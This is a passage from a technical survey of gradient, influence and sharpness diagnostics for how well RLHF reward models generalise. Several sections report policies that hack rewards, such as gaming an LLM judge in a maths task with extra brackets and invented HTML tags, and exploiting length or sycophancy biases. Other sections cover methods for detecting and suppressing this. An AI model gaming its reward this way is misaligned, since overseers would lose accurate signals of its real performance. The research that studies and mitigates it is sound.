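| GSNR | Ratio with 1,000 pairs | Ratio with 80,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

For a whole network, the ratio is the average of its parameters' ratios, weighted by each parameter's share of the fall in training loss. Averaging GSNR itself can give a misleading result. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and one parameter with a GSNR of 0.0001 accounts for 90% of the fall while another with a GSNR of 0.01 accounts for the rest. The true ratio is 0.17, but calculating it from the plain average of the two GSNRs, about 0.005, would give 0.83.

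A GSNR estimate from a single training set is also too high by about 1/n, because the squared average of the training gradients includes the noise term ρ²/n. With 1,000 pairs and a true GSNR of 0.0001, the estimate would average 0.0011, and the formula would give 0.52 instead of 0.09. Subtracting 1/n corrects the estimate on average but leaves it noisy.

### Experiments on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained small networks on ten separate training sets at a time and compared the measured ratio with the one calculated from the gradients. They varied the size of the training sets from 1,000 to 15,000, the width of the network, and the probability of replacing a label at random from 0 to 0.5. Early in training, the two ratios nearly matched in every setting. They diverged later, as the networks fitted their training data,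 but stayed highly correlated even after 2,500 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratios matched less closely from the start, but stayed strongly correlated until training began to converge.

A second experiment compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on random ones. Both reached zero training loss, but the average GSNR rose early in training and stayed high with real labels, while it stayed low throughout with random labels. The failure was therefore visible in the gradients but not in the training loss. The agreement was still slight in absolute terms, with the average share of examples whose gradients had the same sign for a given parameter rising from about 50% to about 56%.

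The rise seems to depend on the network learning new features. When Liu and colleagues froze the first layer of a two-layer network in a small regression task, the GSNR of the second layer fell at the start and stayed low. A reward model starts with features that the language model learned in pretraining, so its GSNR may well follow a different course.

The ratio can also guide training directly. In *Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave parameters with a low GSNR a smaller learning rate, down to a tenth of the normal one. They report that this cut the gap between training and test performance by over 65% when training with very large batches on ImageNet photographs and on text for the language model BERT. Estimating GSNR took little extra computation because they compared average gradients that different processors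 already compute. Each average covers B examples, so the result is about B times the per-example GSNR. The experiment supports the idea that noisy updates widen the gap when test data come from the same source as the training data, but it doesn't show whether GSNR can predict which of several finished models is better.

Such a prediction would depend on when GSNR is measured. Jiang and colleagues argue that GSNR goes to zero as training converges, because the mean gradient does. They cite the same curves that Liu and colleagues describe as staying high. Anyone comparing models would at least have to measure them at the same stage of training.

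### Stiffness and coherent gradients

GSNR compares the gradients of many examples for one parameter at a time. Stiffness, which Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, introduced, compares two examples across all parameters. A small training step on the first example changes the loss on the second by

−ε ⟨g₁, g₂⟩

where ε is the step size and g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients. If the inner product is positive, training on the first example also helps with the second. Fort and colleagues average either its sign or the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so a few very large gradients cannot dominate the result.

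They measured stiffness between pairs of training images, pairs of validation images, and pairs with one of each. Only the mixed pairs directly describe generalisation, but stiffness behaved similarly in all three cases and fell towards zero once the network began to overfit. Stiffness also reflected the images' meaning. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into larger categories, and images from the same category had unusually high stiffness even though the network had never been trained to predict those categories. A developer could similarly measure whether training a reward model on chat comparisons helps or harms its ranking of mathematical answers.

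*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) points out that the number of gradient comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples. For 80,000 preference pairs, there are 3.2 billion comparisons. Fort and colleagues avoided this problem by using subsets of about 500 to 3,000 images. *Extreme Memorization* also proposes an alignment measure normalised by the mean gradient norm, which keeps information about gradient size that cosines discard.

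When only a linear head is trained on fixed representations, cosine stiffness cannot show whether the reward model's head has overfitted. Each preference pair's gradient always lies along the difference between its two representations, so the cosine between two pairs' gradients does not change during training and describes the dataset instead.

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes a hypothesis about why agreement matters. Suppose a network can fit each of two examples in two equally good ways, one that fits both examples and one that fits only that example. The shared direction appears twice in the summed gradient and each private direction only once, so training favours the shared one. The effect grows with the number of examples. If 1,000 gradients of equal size are identical, a step lowers the loss 1,000 times as much as it does when they are all at right angles. Shared directions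 should also be more stable, since removing one example hardly changes them. A later statement of the theory, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), uses this stability to explain generalisation.

Chatterjee tested the idea by shuffling some of the MNIST training labels. The networks eventually fitted all the labels, but they learned the correctly labelled examples first. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, these examples contributed more of the early fall in loss, and the mislabelled examples contributed more later. This gives one reason why stopping early can help, and it fits the drop in held-out accuracy that Verhoeven and colleagues saw in reward models after the first pass through the data. However, the evidence comes from a network with one hidden layer, and Chatterjee calls one of the direct comparisons of gradients only somewhat significant. *Towards understanding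 deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes a follow-up by Chatterjee and Zielinski, which found more evidence for a link between alignment and generalisation but concluded that "this connection is complicated".

### How well the assumptions fit preference data

The formula for the one-step ratio needs small steps, independent examples, and training and test gradients with the same distribution.

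The assumption of small steps is the least problematic, because developers usually fine-tune reward models with low learning rates. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas an optimiser such as Adam rescales the update to each parameter. As long as that scale is roughly constant, it cancels out of the parameter's ratio and changes only the weights in the average.

Preference pairs are often far from independent. Ranking four responses to one prompt yields six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. One person may also judge dozens of pairs. If there are m pairs per person and the gradients of one person's pairs have a correlation of c, the average gradient is as noisy as if there were only

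n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent pairs. In PRISM, each user contributed about 41 of the 57,900 pairs on average. Even a correlation of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, would reduce them to the equivalent of about 11,500. A parameter whose GSNR equals 1/57,900 would then have a ratio of 0.17 instead of 0.50 on pairs from new users. On held-out pairs from the same users the ratio would look better than that, because the test gradients would share the users' peculiarities with the training gradients.

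The remaining assumption, that training and test gradients have the same distribution, requires that the model has not yet fitted the training examples and that the test data come from the same source as the training data. The first condition is more realistic for a reward model trained for a single pass than for a classifier trained for thousands, because every batch is new to the model during the first pass. The second condition fails once a policy begins to move away from its starting point.

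The derivation is easy to extend to a different source. If the mean gradient on the new data is g′, the expected fall in test loss becomes λgg′, and for one parameter

ratio = (g′ / g) · r / (r + 1/n)

GSNR determines only the second factor. The first factor compares the parameter change that would reduce the loss on the training pairs with the one that would reduce it on the new pairs, and it is negative if the two changes are in opposite directions. Agreement among the training gradients gives no information about the first factor.

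Even on familiar data, the one-step ratio is based on loss rather than ranking. Verhoeven and colleagues observed score differences widening on pairs with a clear winner. A step that does only this can have a high ratio without correcting any rankings.

### When every pair favours the longer response

Suppose a reward model scores responses from two features, length and correctness, with both weights starting at zero. In its 1,000 training pairs, the chosen response is always longer, by 0.5 units in half the pairs and 1.5 in the other half. The chosen response is more correct by one unit in 60% of the pairs and less correct by one unit in 40%, independently of the difference in length. In a second dataset, the differences have the same sizes, but the longer response is chosen in only half the pairs.

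| Training data | GSNR, length | GSNR, correctness | Predicted one-step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response always wins | 4 | 0.042 | 0.999 |
| Longer response wins half the time | 0 | 0.042 | 0.95 |

The first dataset is better by this diagnostic. Suppose both reward models then score pairs from a policy that has learned to pad its answers, so that the better response in each pair is one unit more correct and one unit shorter. After one step on the first dataset, the weight on length is five times the weight on correctness, so the model scores the padded answer higher. The step raises the loss on the new pairs by about 0.77 for every unit it lowers the training loss. A step on the second dataset lowers the loss on the new pairs.

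The gradients in the first dataset agree because the pairs share a bias, and GSNR cannot distinguish a shared bias from a shared truth. GSNR did detect classifiers fitting to random noise, but that is a different fault. Reward models can have both faults, but the length, style and formatting shortcuts found in real preference data are shared biases.

Some work on image classification fits this view of high GSNR under distribution shift. Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, trained classifiers on three kinds of image and tested them on a fourth. At each training step they switched off parts of the network, targeting those with the highest GSNR, so that the network had to learn from less dominant features. They report consistent improvements over existing methods. They attribute these to an increase in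 the GSNR of the network as a whole, so they do not treat a high value as a warning sign.

No published study appears to have measured GSNR in a pool of reward models and checked whether it predicts which of them generalise best. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, call GSNR research in general "relatively underexplored". *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) comes somewhat closer to RLHF. It calculates a version of the ratio from eight responses to each mathematics prompt, but uses it to compare two ways of training a policy. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a different gradient measure and applies it to classifiers. The case for using GSNR on reward models therefore rests on the derivation and on experiments with other kinds of network.

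### Influence functions

To detect a shared bias, a developer needs some examples in which the bias leads to the wrong answer. Influence functions compare the gradient of each training pair with the gradient on such a validation set. They estimate how fast the validation loss would change if the pair had slightly more weight in training:

influence of pair i = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the pair's gradient, ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Giving the pair more weight shifts the best parameters by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, and multiplying this shift by the validation gradient gives the change in validation loss. A positive value means that the pair is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the validation loss.

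Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the inner product used in stiffness with its sign reversed. The Hessian changes the weight given to each direction. Suppose a pair has gradient (1, −1) and the validation set has gradient (1, 1), so their inner product is zero. If the training loss has a curvature of 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, the influence is −(1/4 − 1/0.25) = 3.75, and the pair is harmful. The rest of the training data constrain the first parameter tightly and the second only loosely, so the pair moves the second much further.

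The formula assumes that the model minimises a strictly convex loss, which is not true of neural networks, but it avoids the repeated retraining that counterfactual memorisation requires. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied it to reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and trained with LoRA. They approximated the inverse Hessian and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 while roughly preserving inner products. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds.

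#### Finding biased labels

In their main experiment, Min and colleagues used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses or, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The validation sets held 2,629 pairs with a concise chosen response and 171 with a helpful, unsycophantic one.

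Ranking the training pairs by influence detected the flipped labels with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on the model's uncertainty or on distance from the validation examples. At the same false positive rate, the ranking also detected 5.3% more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o for length and 14.8% more for sycophancy.

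They then looked for mistakes in the original labels. People examined the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the concise validation set, along with 100 random pairs:

| Pairs examined | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Influence is thus a good way to choose which pairs to recheck, but correcting them automatically would work poorly, since flipping all 100 labels would have fixed 47 and made 38 wrong. Flipping harmful labels and retraining did raise accuracy on the concise and unsycophantic sets, but those same sets were used to choose which labels to flip.

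The choice of validation set matters more than its size. Fifty validation pairs were enough to find the biased labels accurately. When Min and colleagues took the validation pairs from a different preference dataset, HelpSteer2, the area under the curve dropped to 0.620. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about on-policy responses, because their validation pairs would differ from the training data by design.

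Du and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when training weights continuously follow the validation gradient. In their analysis of image classifiers trained on synthetic pictures, an example gains weight if its gradient agrees with the validation gradient better than the weighted average does. Each gain raises that average, which makes it harder for other examples to exceed it. In their experiments, one example in a batch of 64 or 256 ended up with 5% to 25% of the total weight. Larger batches reduced the problem.

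#### Advising a labeller

In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who can label only 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both judge a response by a weighted sum of its scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob's weights are wrong. They trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used Alice's pairs as the validation set. They then fitted a classifier to separate Bob's helpful pairs from his harmful ones and used it to update his weights.

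Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. Both fell when the same procedure used distance-based methods. The simulated conditions favour the method, since both labellers give every response identical scores and Bob changes his habits exactly as indicated by the calculation. Min and colleagues suggest testing the method with real labellers.

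### A theory of reward margins

Gradient agreement also underlies one of the few theorems about generalisation in preference learning. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study the implicit reward model that DPO produces. They follow the reward margin, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, which must be positive for the ranking to be correct. In the simplest case, each response is a single token and training adjusts only the last layer. The margin of a new pair then grows at a rate proportional to

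Σᵢ (prediction error on pair i) · (response match) · (similarity of prompts)

The sum runs over the training pairs. The response match is 2 if the new pair has the same chosen and rejected tokens as pair i, −2 if they are swapped, and 0 if all four tokens differ. The similarity is the inner product of the two prompts' representations. So when the prompts have similar representations, a training pair helps with the new pair if people prefer the same answer in both, and does harm if the preference is reversed.

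To get a guarantee from this, Im and Li assume that the prompts concern K concepts, such as a taste for risk. Each concept has one cluster of prompts that express it and one of prompts that express the opposite, with Q training examples per cluster. Within a cluster the preferred answer is always the same, and different concepts vary along directions at right angles to one another. The clusters must also be tight. The conditions imply that a typical prompt lies no more than about 0.56 units from the centre of its cluster, while the two centres for a concept are 2 units apart. With high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly after a limited amount of training is then at most

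2KQ² · e^(−Q^(1/4)/6)

This simplified bound is of little use as a number because, even for one concept, it stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until Q reaches about 5.6 billion. The paper also derives a tighter bound. The simplified bound is still useful for showing that more examples per concept and less interference between concepts help.

The experiments support parts of this account. In Llama-2-7B's representations, statements about different personality traits shared a common component, and once it was subtracted, the remainders for different traits were nearly at right angles to one another. Im and Li then fine-tuned all of the model's parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits. With more traits, margins grew more slowly on both training and new statements. But the theorem requires the number of examples per cluster to be at least a fifth of the number of dimensions in the representation.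 Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so it would need 820 examples, and the dataset has only 500. The results therefore agree with the trend in the theory rather than with the theorem itself.

For longer responses, Im and Li derive a similar but more complicated expression, without a guarantee. The theorem covers only new pairs from the training distribution, and they warn that the similarities may mean little for prompts unlike any in training. Besides margins, Pukdee and colleagues measured the connection between training and test comparisons, which addresses that gap. They suggest using this connection as a practical diagnostic, which would require at least a sample of the comparisons the reward model will face.

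### Gradient fingerprints

Gradients can also help detect reward hacking in a policy's responses. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) takes a prompt and a policy's reasoning, and computes the gradient that would make this reasoning more likely. It compresses each gradient into a short vector, the fingerprint, and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert (in the experiments, a strong language model) inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacking.

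On multiple-choice logic problems that the policy could answer correctly without sound reasoning, the method reached an F1 score of about 80%, compared with about 40% for a language model that read the reasoning. F1 combines the share of hacking responses that were flagged with the share of flagged responses that were hacking. The method worked less well when more than 90% of the responses were hacking, because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size. It classifies responses from a policy rewarded by automatic checks of its answers, so its scores do not measure how well a reward model generalises.

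## Sharpness of the reward

Gradient norms and gradient agreement describe a reward model at its current parameters. Sharpness measures how much a loss or a score changes after a small move away from the current point. The idea that flat solutions generalise better dates from the 1990s, and researchers now apply it to three different quantities in RLHF. Evidence about one of them may not apply to the others.

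| Name | What moves slightly | What may change a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Loss sharpness | The reward model's parameters | The reward model's training loss |
| Response sharpness | The response | The score that the reward model gives it |
| Policy sharpness | The policy's parameters | The average score of the policy's responses |

Before fine-tuning starts, a developer can fully measure only loss sharpness. They can measure response sharpness on the starting policy's responses, but not on those the policy will write later. Wu and colleagues' tests with reworded text are a rough measure of response sharpness. The developer can also measure policy sharpness at the start, but the argument for its importance concerns the policy at the end of fine-tuning.

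### Sharpness of the training loss

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define loss sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a small distance ρ of the current parameters w:

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [ L(w + ε) − L(w) ]

They motivate it with a bound showing that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within that distance, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². Like the one-step ratio for GSNR, the bound covers only new data from the same source as the training data, not the policy's later responses.

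Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient, moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, and computes the gradient again there. It then uses this second gradient to update the original parameters. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, SAM cut one classifier's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. It also handled wrong training labels about as well as methods designed for them, which is a reason to try it on preference data, where labellers often disagree. But these experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show whether a flatter reward model ranks responses better.

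#### Sharpness depends on how the network is written down

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in loss sharpness. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit outputs b · max(0, ax) and should output 1 when x is 1. The loss (ab − 1)² is zero at a = b = 1 and also at a = 10, b = 0.1, but the largest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Both settings give the same output for every x, so they generalise equally well despite the difference in curvature.

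Reward models have the same problem. Scaling up the representations tenfold makes gradient norms at the final layer ten times as large and multiplies the curvature there by a hundred.

One reply is to measure sharpness in a way that such rescaling cannot affect. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a modification of existing measures with this property. A later measure from the same line of work, Relative Flatness, multiplies the curvature at the last layer by the size of that layer's weights. For a reward model with a linear head and fixed representations, it works out as

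‖w‖² · average over training pairs of σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖²

where d is the score difference and h⁺ and h⁻ are the two representations. Rescaling the representations now cancels out. A developer could compute this from the training pairs alone, but it would share a weakness with gradient norms. The factor σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) is nearly zero when the margins are wide, so a model that separates its training pairs easily by length would look very flat.

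*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used Relative Flatness and a similar measure to compare image classifiers trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. Networks trained with these methods were often sharper than those trained without them, yet had better accuracy and calibration. Even SAM often raised the measured sharpness. Among networks trained without any of these methods, flatter ones did tend to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. A developer comparing reward models from different training recipes therefore can't assume that the flatter one is better, although that assumption has some support when the models come from the same recipe.

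Sharpness also depends on when in training it is measured. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021) reports that, in an experiment on handwritten digits, sharpness kept falling after the network had fitted all its training data, while the function it computed stayed the same.

### From a small policy gradient to an accurate reward

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues connect policy sharpness to errors in the reward model. Their argument starts from the policy gradient, the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters.

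The first claim is that keeping this gradient small steers training towards flat maxima. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, so a small value at one point doesn't show that the peak is flat. But training is noisy and rarely stays exactly at the top. If the average reward falls away as 50x² around a sharp peak and as 0.5x² around a flat one, then at a distance of 0.01 the gradient has size 1 near the sharp peak and 0.01 near the flat one. A penalty on the gradient therefore favours flat peaks over sharp ones.

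They then argue that a policy at a flat maximum rarely writes two near-identical responses with very different proxy scores. In their proof, a response is a point in space, and the policy produces a mean response plus Gaussian noise Z. A small change in the policy's parameters moves the mean. If no such move lowers the average reward much, the proxy reward cannot be steep near the mean. Suppose that moving the mean by up to a distance D lowers the average reward by at most m, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most c per unit of distance. The slope at the mean is then at most

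G = m/D + cD/2 + c · E‖Z‖

where E‖Z‖ is the average length of the noise. Call two responses a sharp pair if they lie within a distance δ of each other and their proxy scores differ by more than K. If K/δ is greater than G, a sharp pair must include at least one response further than (K/δ − G)/c from the mean. This limits P, the probability that two responses drawn independently from the policy form a sharp pair:

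P ≤ 2 · Prob( ‖Z‖ > (K/δ − G)/c )

For example, suppose responses are one-dimensional, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, c = D = δ = 1, and K = 2. Then P is at most 0.18 when m = 0.25, and at most 0.07 at a flatter maximum where m = 0.05.

Finally, sharp pairs are errors if the true reward is smooth. Suppose that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so two responses within δ of each other differ in true reward by at most Lδ. Then, provided that K is greater than Lδ,

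excess loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The excess loss is the proxy's average Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of the policy's responses minus the true reward's loss on the same pairs.

The proof uses the fact that, for any pair, the excess loss equals the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the proxy's prediction. On a sharp pair, the true probability lies between σ(−Lδ) and σ(Lδ), but the prediction is above σ(K) or below σ(−K). The two therefore differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ), and by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least twice the square of that gap.

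With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the proxy assigns the item it scores higher in each sharp pair a probability above 0.881, although the true probability is at most 0.622. The bound is 2 × 0.258² × 0.1, or about 0.013, which is small compared with the loss of 0.693 for a model that treats every pair as a tie. The bound is always below P/2, because σ(K) − σ(Lδ) is always less than a half.

### Where the argument can fail

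The proof assumes a Gaussian policy and continuous responses, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring distance between responses in a representation that reflects meaning. Without a specific distance, nobody can compute L, δ or P for text, so the bound helps explain a mechanism in RLHF, but nobody can calculate its value.

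The true reward may not be smooth either. Changing one letter can break a correct program, and a reward model that scores the two versions far apart is then correct. The argument counts this as an error unless the chosen distance also places the two programs far apart. The paper raises the same problem for mathematical answers, where arguably only one answer in a specific format deserves any reward.

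A third gap matters more for reward models trained on human preferences. The bound shows that sharp pairs cause error, but it doesn't show that a policy without sharp pairs has an accurate reward. A reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly flat and useless. More realistically, suppose that a reward model adds 0.01 points per extra word. Near-identical responses get nearly identical scores, yet a policy that grows its answers from 100 words to 500 gains four points from length alone. The paper warns that penalising the gradient could cause reward hacking if the proxy has a flat but wrong maximum, and that a small gradient norm would then be misleading. This was not observed in the paper's experiments. But the length and style shortcuts that other researchers have found in reward models are broad tendencies, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to be sharp.

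### Gradient norm and accuracy during fine-tuning

To test the link directly, the team fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on the Reddit summarisation task, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward. They used a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from that response's score. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

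At each checkpoint, they estimated policy sharpness by perturbing the parameters in 32 random directions and recording the largest drop in average reward. They also used the gold model to label pairs of the current policy's responses, and computed the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs. In each of the run's several rounds, the gradient norm spiked and the reward climbed quickly, and then the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley-Terry loss fell together.

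This is suggestive but thin evidence for a diagnostic. It comes from one run, without a correlation coefficient, and any two quantities that decline over a round will appear related. The Bradley-Terry loss on a policy's own responses also depends on how hard those responses are to tell apart, which changes as the policy changes.

A second experiment is more informative because the researchers controlled the gradient. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with penalties of different strengths on the gradient norm, and measured the proxy's loss on 4,096 pairs labelled by the gold model. Stronger penalties gave a lower loss. With a strong enough penalty, the loss fell below its value at the start of fine-tuning, which they did not see with a KL penalty.

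### Reference resets

The rounds in the Pythia run came from reference resets. Normally the KL penalty compares the policy with the supervised model throughout training. With resets, the developer periodically replaces that reference with the current policy, in this run every 200 steps. The 2025 experiments on off-policy correction had already shown that updating the reference helps on its own. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries, as judged by the gold model.

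| Policy | Before fine-tuning | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker penalty does not seem to fully explain why resets help. Under the formula for the optimal policy, k rounds with penalty weight β have the same optimum as one round with weight β/k. The team therefore tried lowering β from the start and, separately, lowering it on a schedule. The schedule helped, but neither change matched the resets. In one comparison, a run with resets and a run with a weaker fixed penalty reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

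The path the policy takes therefore matters, as well as the endpoint given by the formula. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the benefit to the flatter regions that the policy reaches late in each round. They also point out that resets keep the policy close to the good region found in the previous round, which could help for reasons unrelated to flatness. Resets hardly changed DPO's results, and they suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

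### Penalising the gradient directly

Gradient regularisation adds the penalty explicitly. The policy maximises

average proxy reward − γ ‖policy gradient‖²

where γ sets the strength. Differentiating the penalty exactly would be expensive, so the method approximates it. It computes the policy gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two. In a mathematics experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds anyway.

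The main RLHF test used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the final responses against reference answers. Gradient regularisation replaced the KL penalty.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
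| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The team repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline three times, including the reward model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. This advantage is consistent but small compared with the variation between repetitions, in which the KL penalty alone scored from 25.1% to 38.5%. Resets came out ahead in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

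The largest gains came where the proxy had an obvious flaw. On school mathematics problems, a small language model with access to the correct answer judged the policy's work. Without any penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Policies trained without a penalty had learned to get full marks from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which is the kind of sharp peak in the reward that the theory describes. In a run with a smaller policy, the gradient norm rose as the true accuracy fell.

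Some results fit the theory less well. Strictly, the policy should write new responses after the small move in its parameters, but the method reuses the old ones to save time. When the team used new responses on Reddit summaries, the best win rate was 53.0%, compared with 58.4% for reused ones. They attribute the drop to the extra noise that new responses bring. Applying the move to all the parameters, instead of leaving out the input and output layers, also lowered the best win rate, to 53.6%. Each figure comes from a single seed, but the results leave some doubt about whether flatness fully explains why the method works.

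SAM amounts to gradient regularisation with particular settings. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to language models rewarded by automatic checks of their answers, and cites earlier work in which flatter rewards made policies more robust to disturbances in their actions and surroundings. That setting has no learned reward model, so any benefit cannot come from better reward-model accuracy.

### Reward models for images

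Response sharpness is easier to define for images, because changing every pixel slightly gives a nearby image. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measure it as the average drop from an image's score to the lowest score within a small distance ρ:

average over images x of [ r(x) − min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of r(x + ε) ]

In practice, they take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against a reward model called HPSv2 and tracked sharpness and preference quality during training. The correlation between sharpness and quality was −0.802 on one measure of quality and −0.669 on another.

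The two measures were scores from PickScore and ImageReward, which are themselves reward models trained on human preferences, rather than ratings from people. The correlations show that as HPSv2 became sharper on the generated images, the other two models gave those images lower scores. That is useful evidence of overfitting to HPSv2, but it would not reveal errors that all three models share. The measurements also come from different points in the fine-tuning of a single generator, so a common trend over time could produce much of the correlation. Kim and Sim report that they used one step instead of several because it correlated best with generalisation, which probably makes the correlations somewhat stronger than they would be in a fresh test.

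Kim and Sim's remedy is to train the generator on the lowest score found under small perturbations of the image and the generator's parameters, instead of on the original score. With a fine-tuning method called AlignProp, this raised the ImageReward score on one set of prompts from 0.032 to 0.528. With another method, DRTune, PickScore rose only from 21.91 to 21.92. Seventeen people also compared images made with and without the remedy, but Kim and Sim describe that study as too small for firm conclusions, and it did not test the link between sharpness and quality.

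The result may transfer poorly to text. These image generators learn from the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, so training pushes the images in the directions that raise the reward fastest. In RLHF, the policy learns only from a score for each complete response.

### How easily an update changes direction

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues propose a related method that again considers small changes to the reward model's own parameters, but does so for each response separately. They ask how large a change would flip the sign of a response's advantage and so reverse its update.

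With a linear head, the answer is simple. If h_j is the representation of response j and h̄ is the average over its group, the advantage is A_j = w · (h_j − h̄). Changing the weights w by a vector v changes the advantage by v · (h_j − h̄), which is at most the length of v times the distance from h_j to h̄. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

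The certified radius is Δ_j, and no change to the head shorter than this can flip the sign of the advantage. A response with an advantage of 0.5 has a radius of 1 if it lies 0.5 from the group's average representation, but only 0.1 if it lies 5 away.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error the developer wants to guard against. At ε = 0.2, the response with the radius of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage. The response with the radius of 0.1 gets a multiplier of −1, so the policy moves away from it even though it scored above average. Ono and colleagues choose ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of responses, 40% in one experiment, has a radius below ε. The updates for those responses all reverse. Choosing ε this way also deals with the rescaling objection, because any rescaling that shrinks the radii shrinks ε by the same factor.

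Computing the radius requires no labels and no access to the reward model's training data, and a developer could do it on the starting policy's responses before fine-tuning. The radius also tracks robustness to perturbations beyond the head. Its rank correlation with how often the advantage kept its sign was 0.72 when Ono and colleagues perturbed the whole reward model, and 0.67 when they perturbed its input. For responses with a larger radius, the advantage also had the same sign under the gold model more often. However, the radius grows with the size of the advantage, and large advantages are presumably more often correct, so comparing the radius with the size of the advantage alone would be a useful control.

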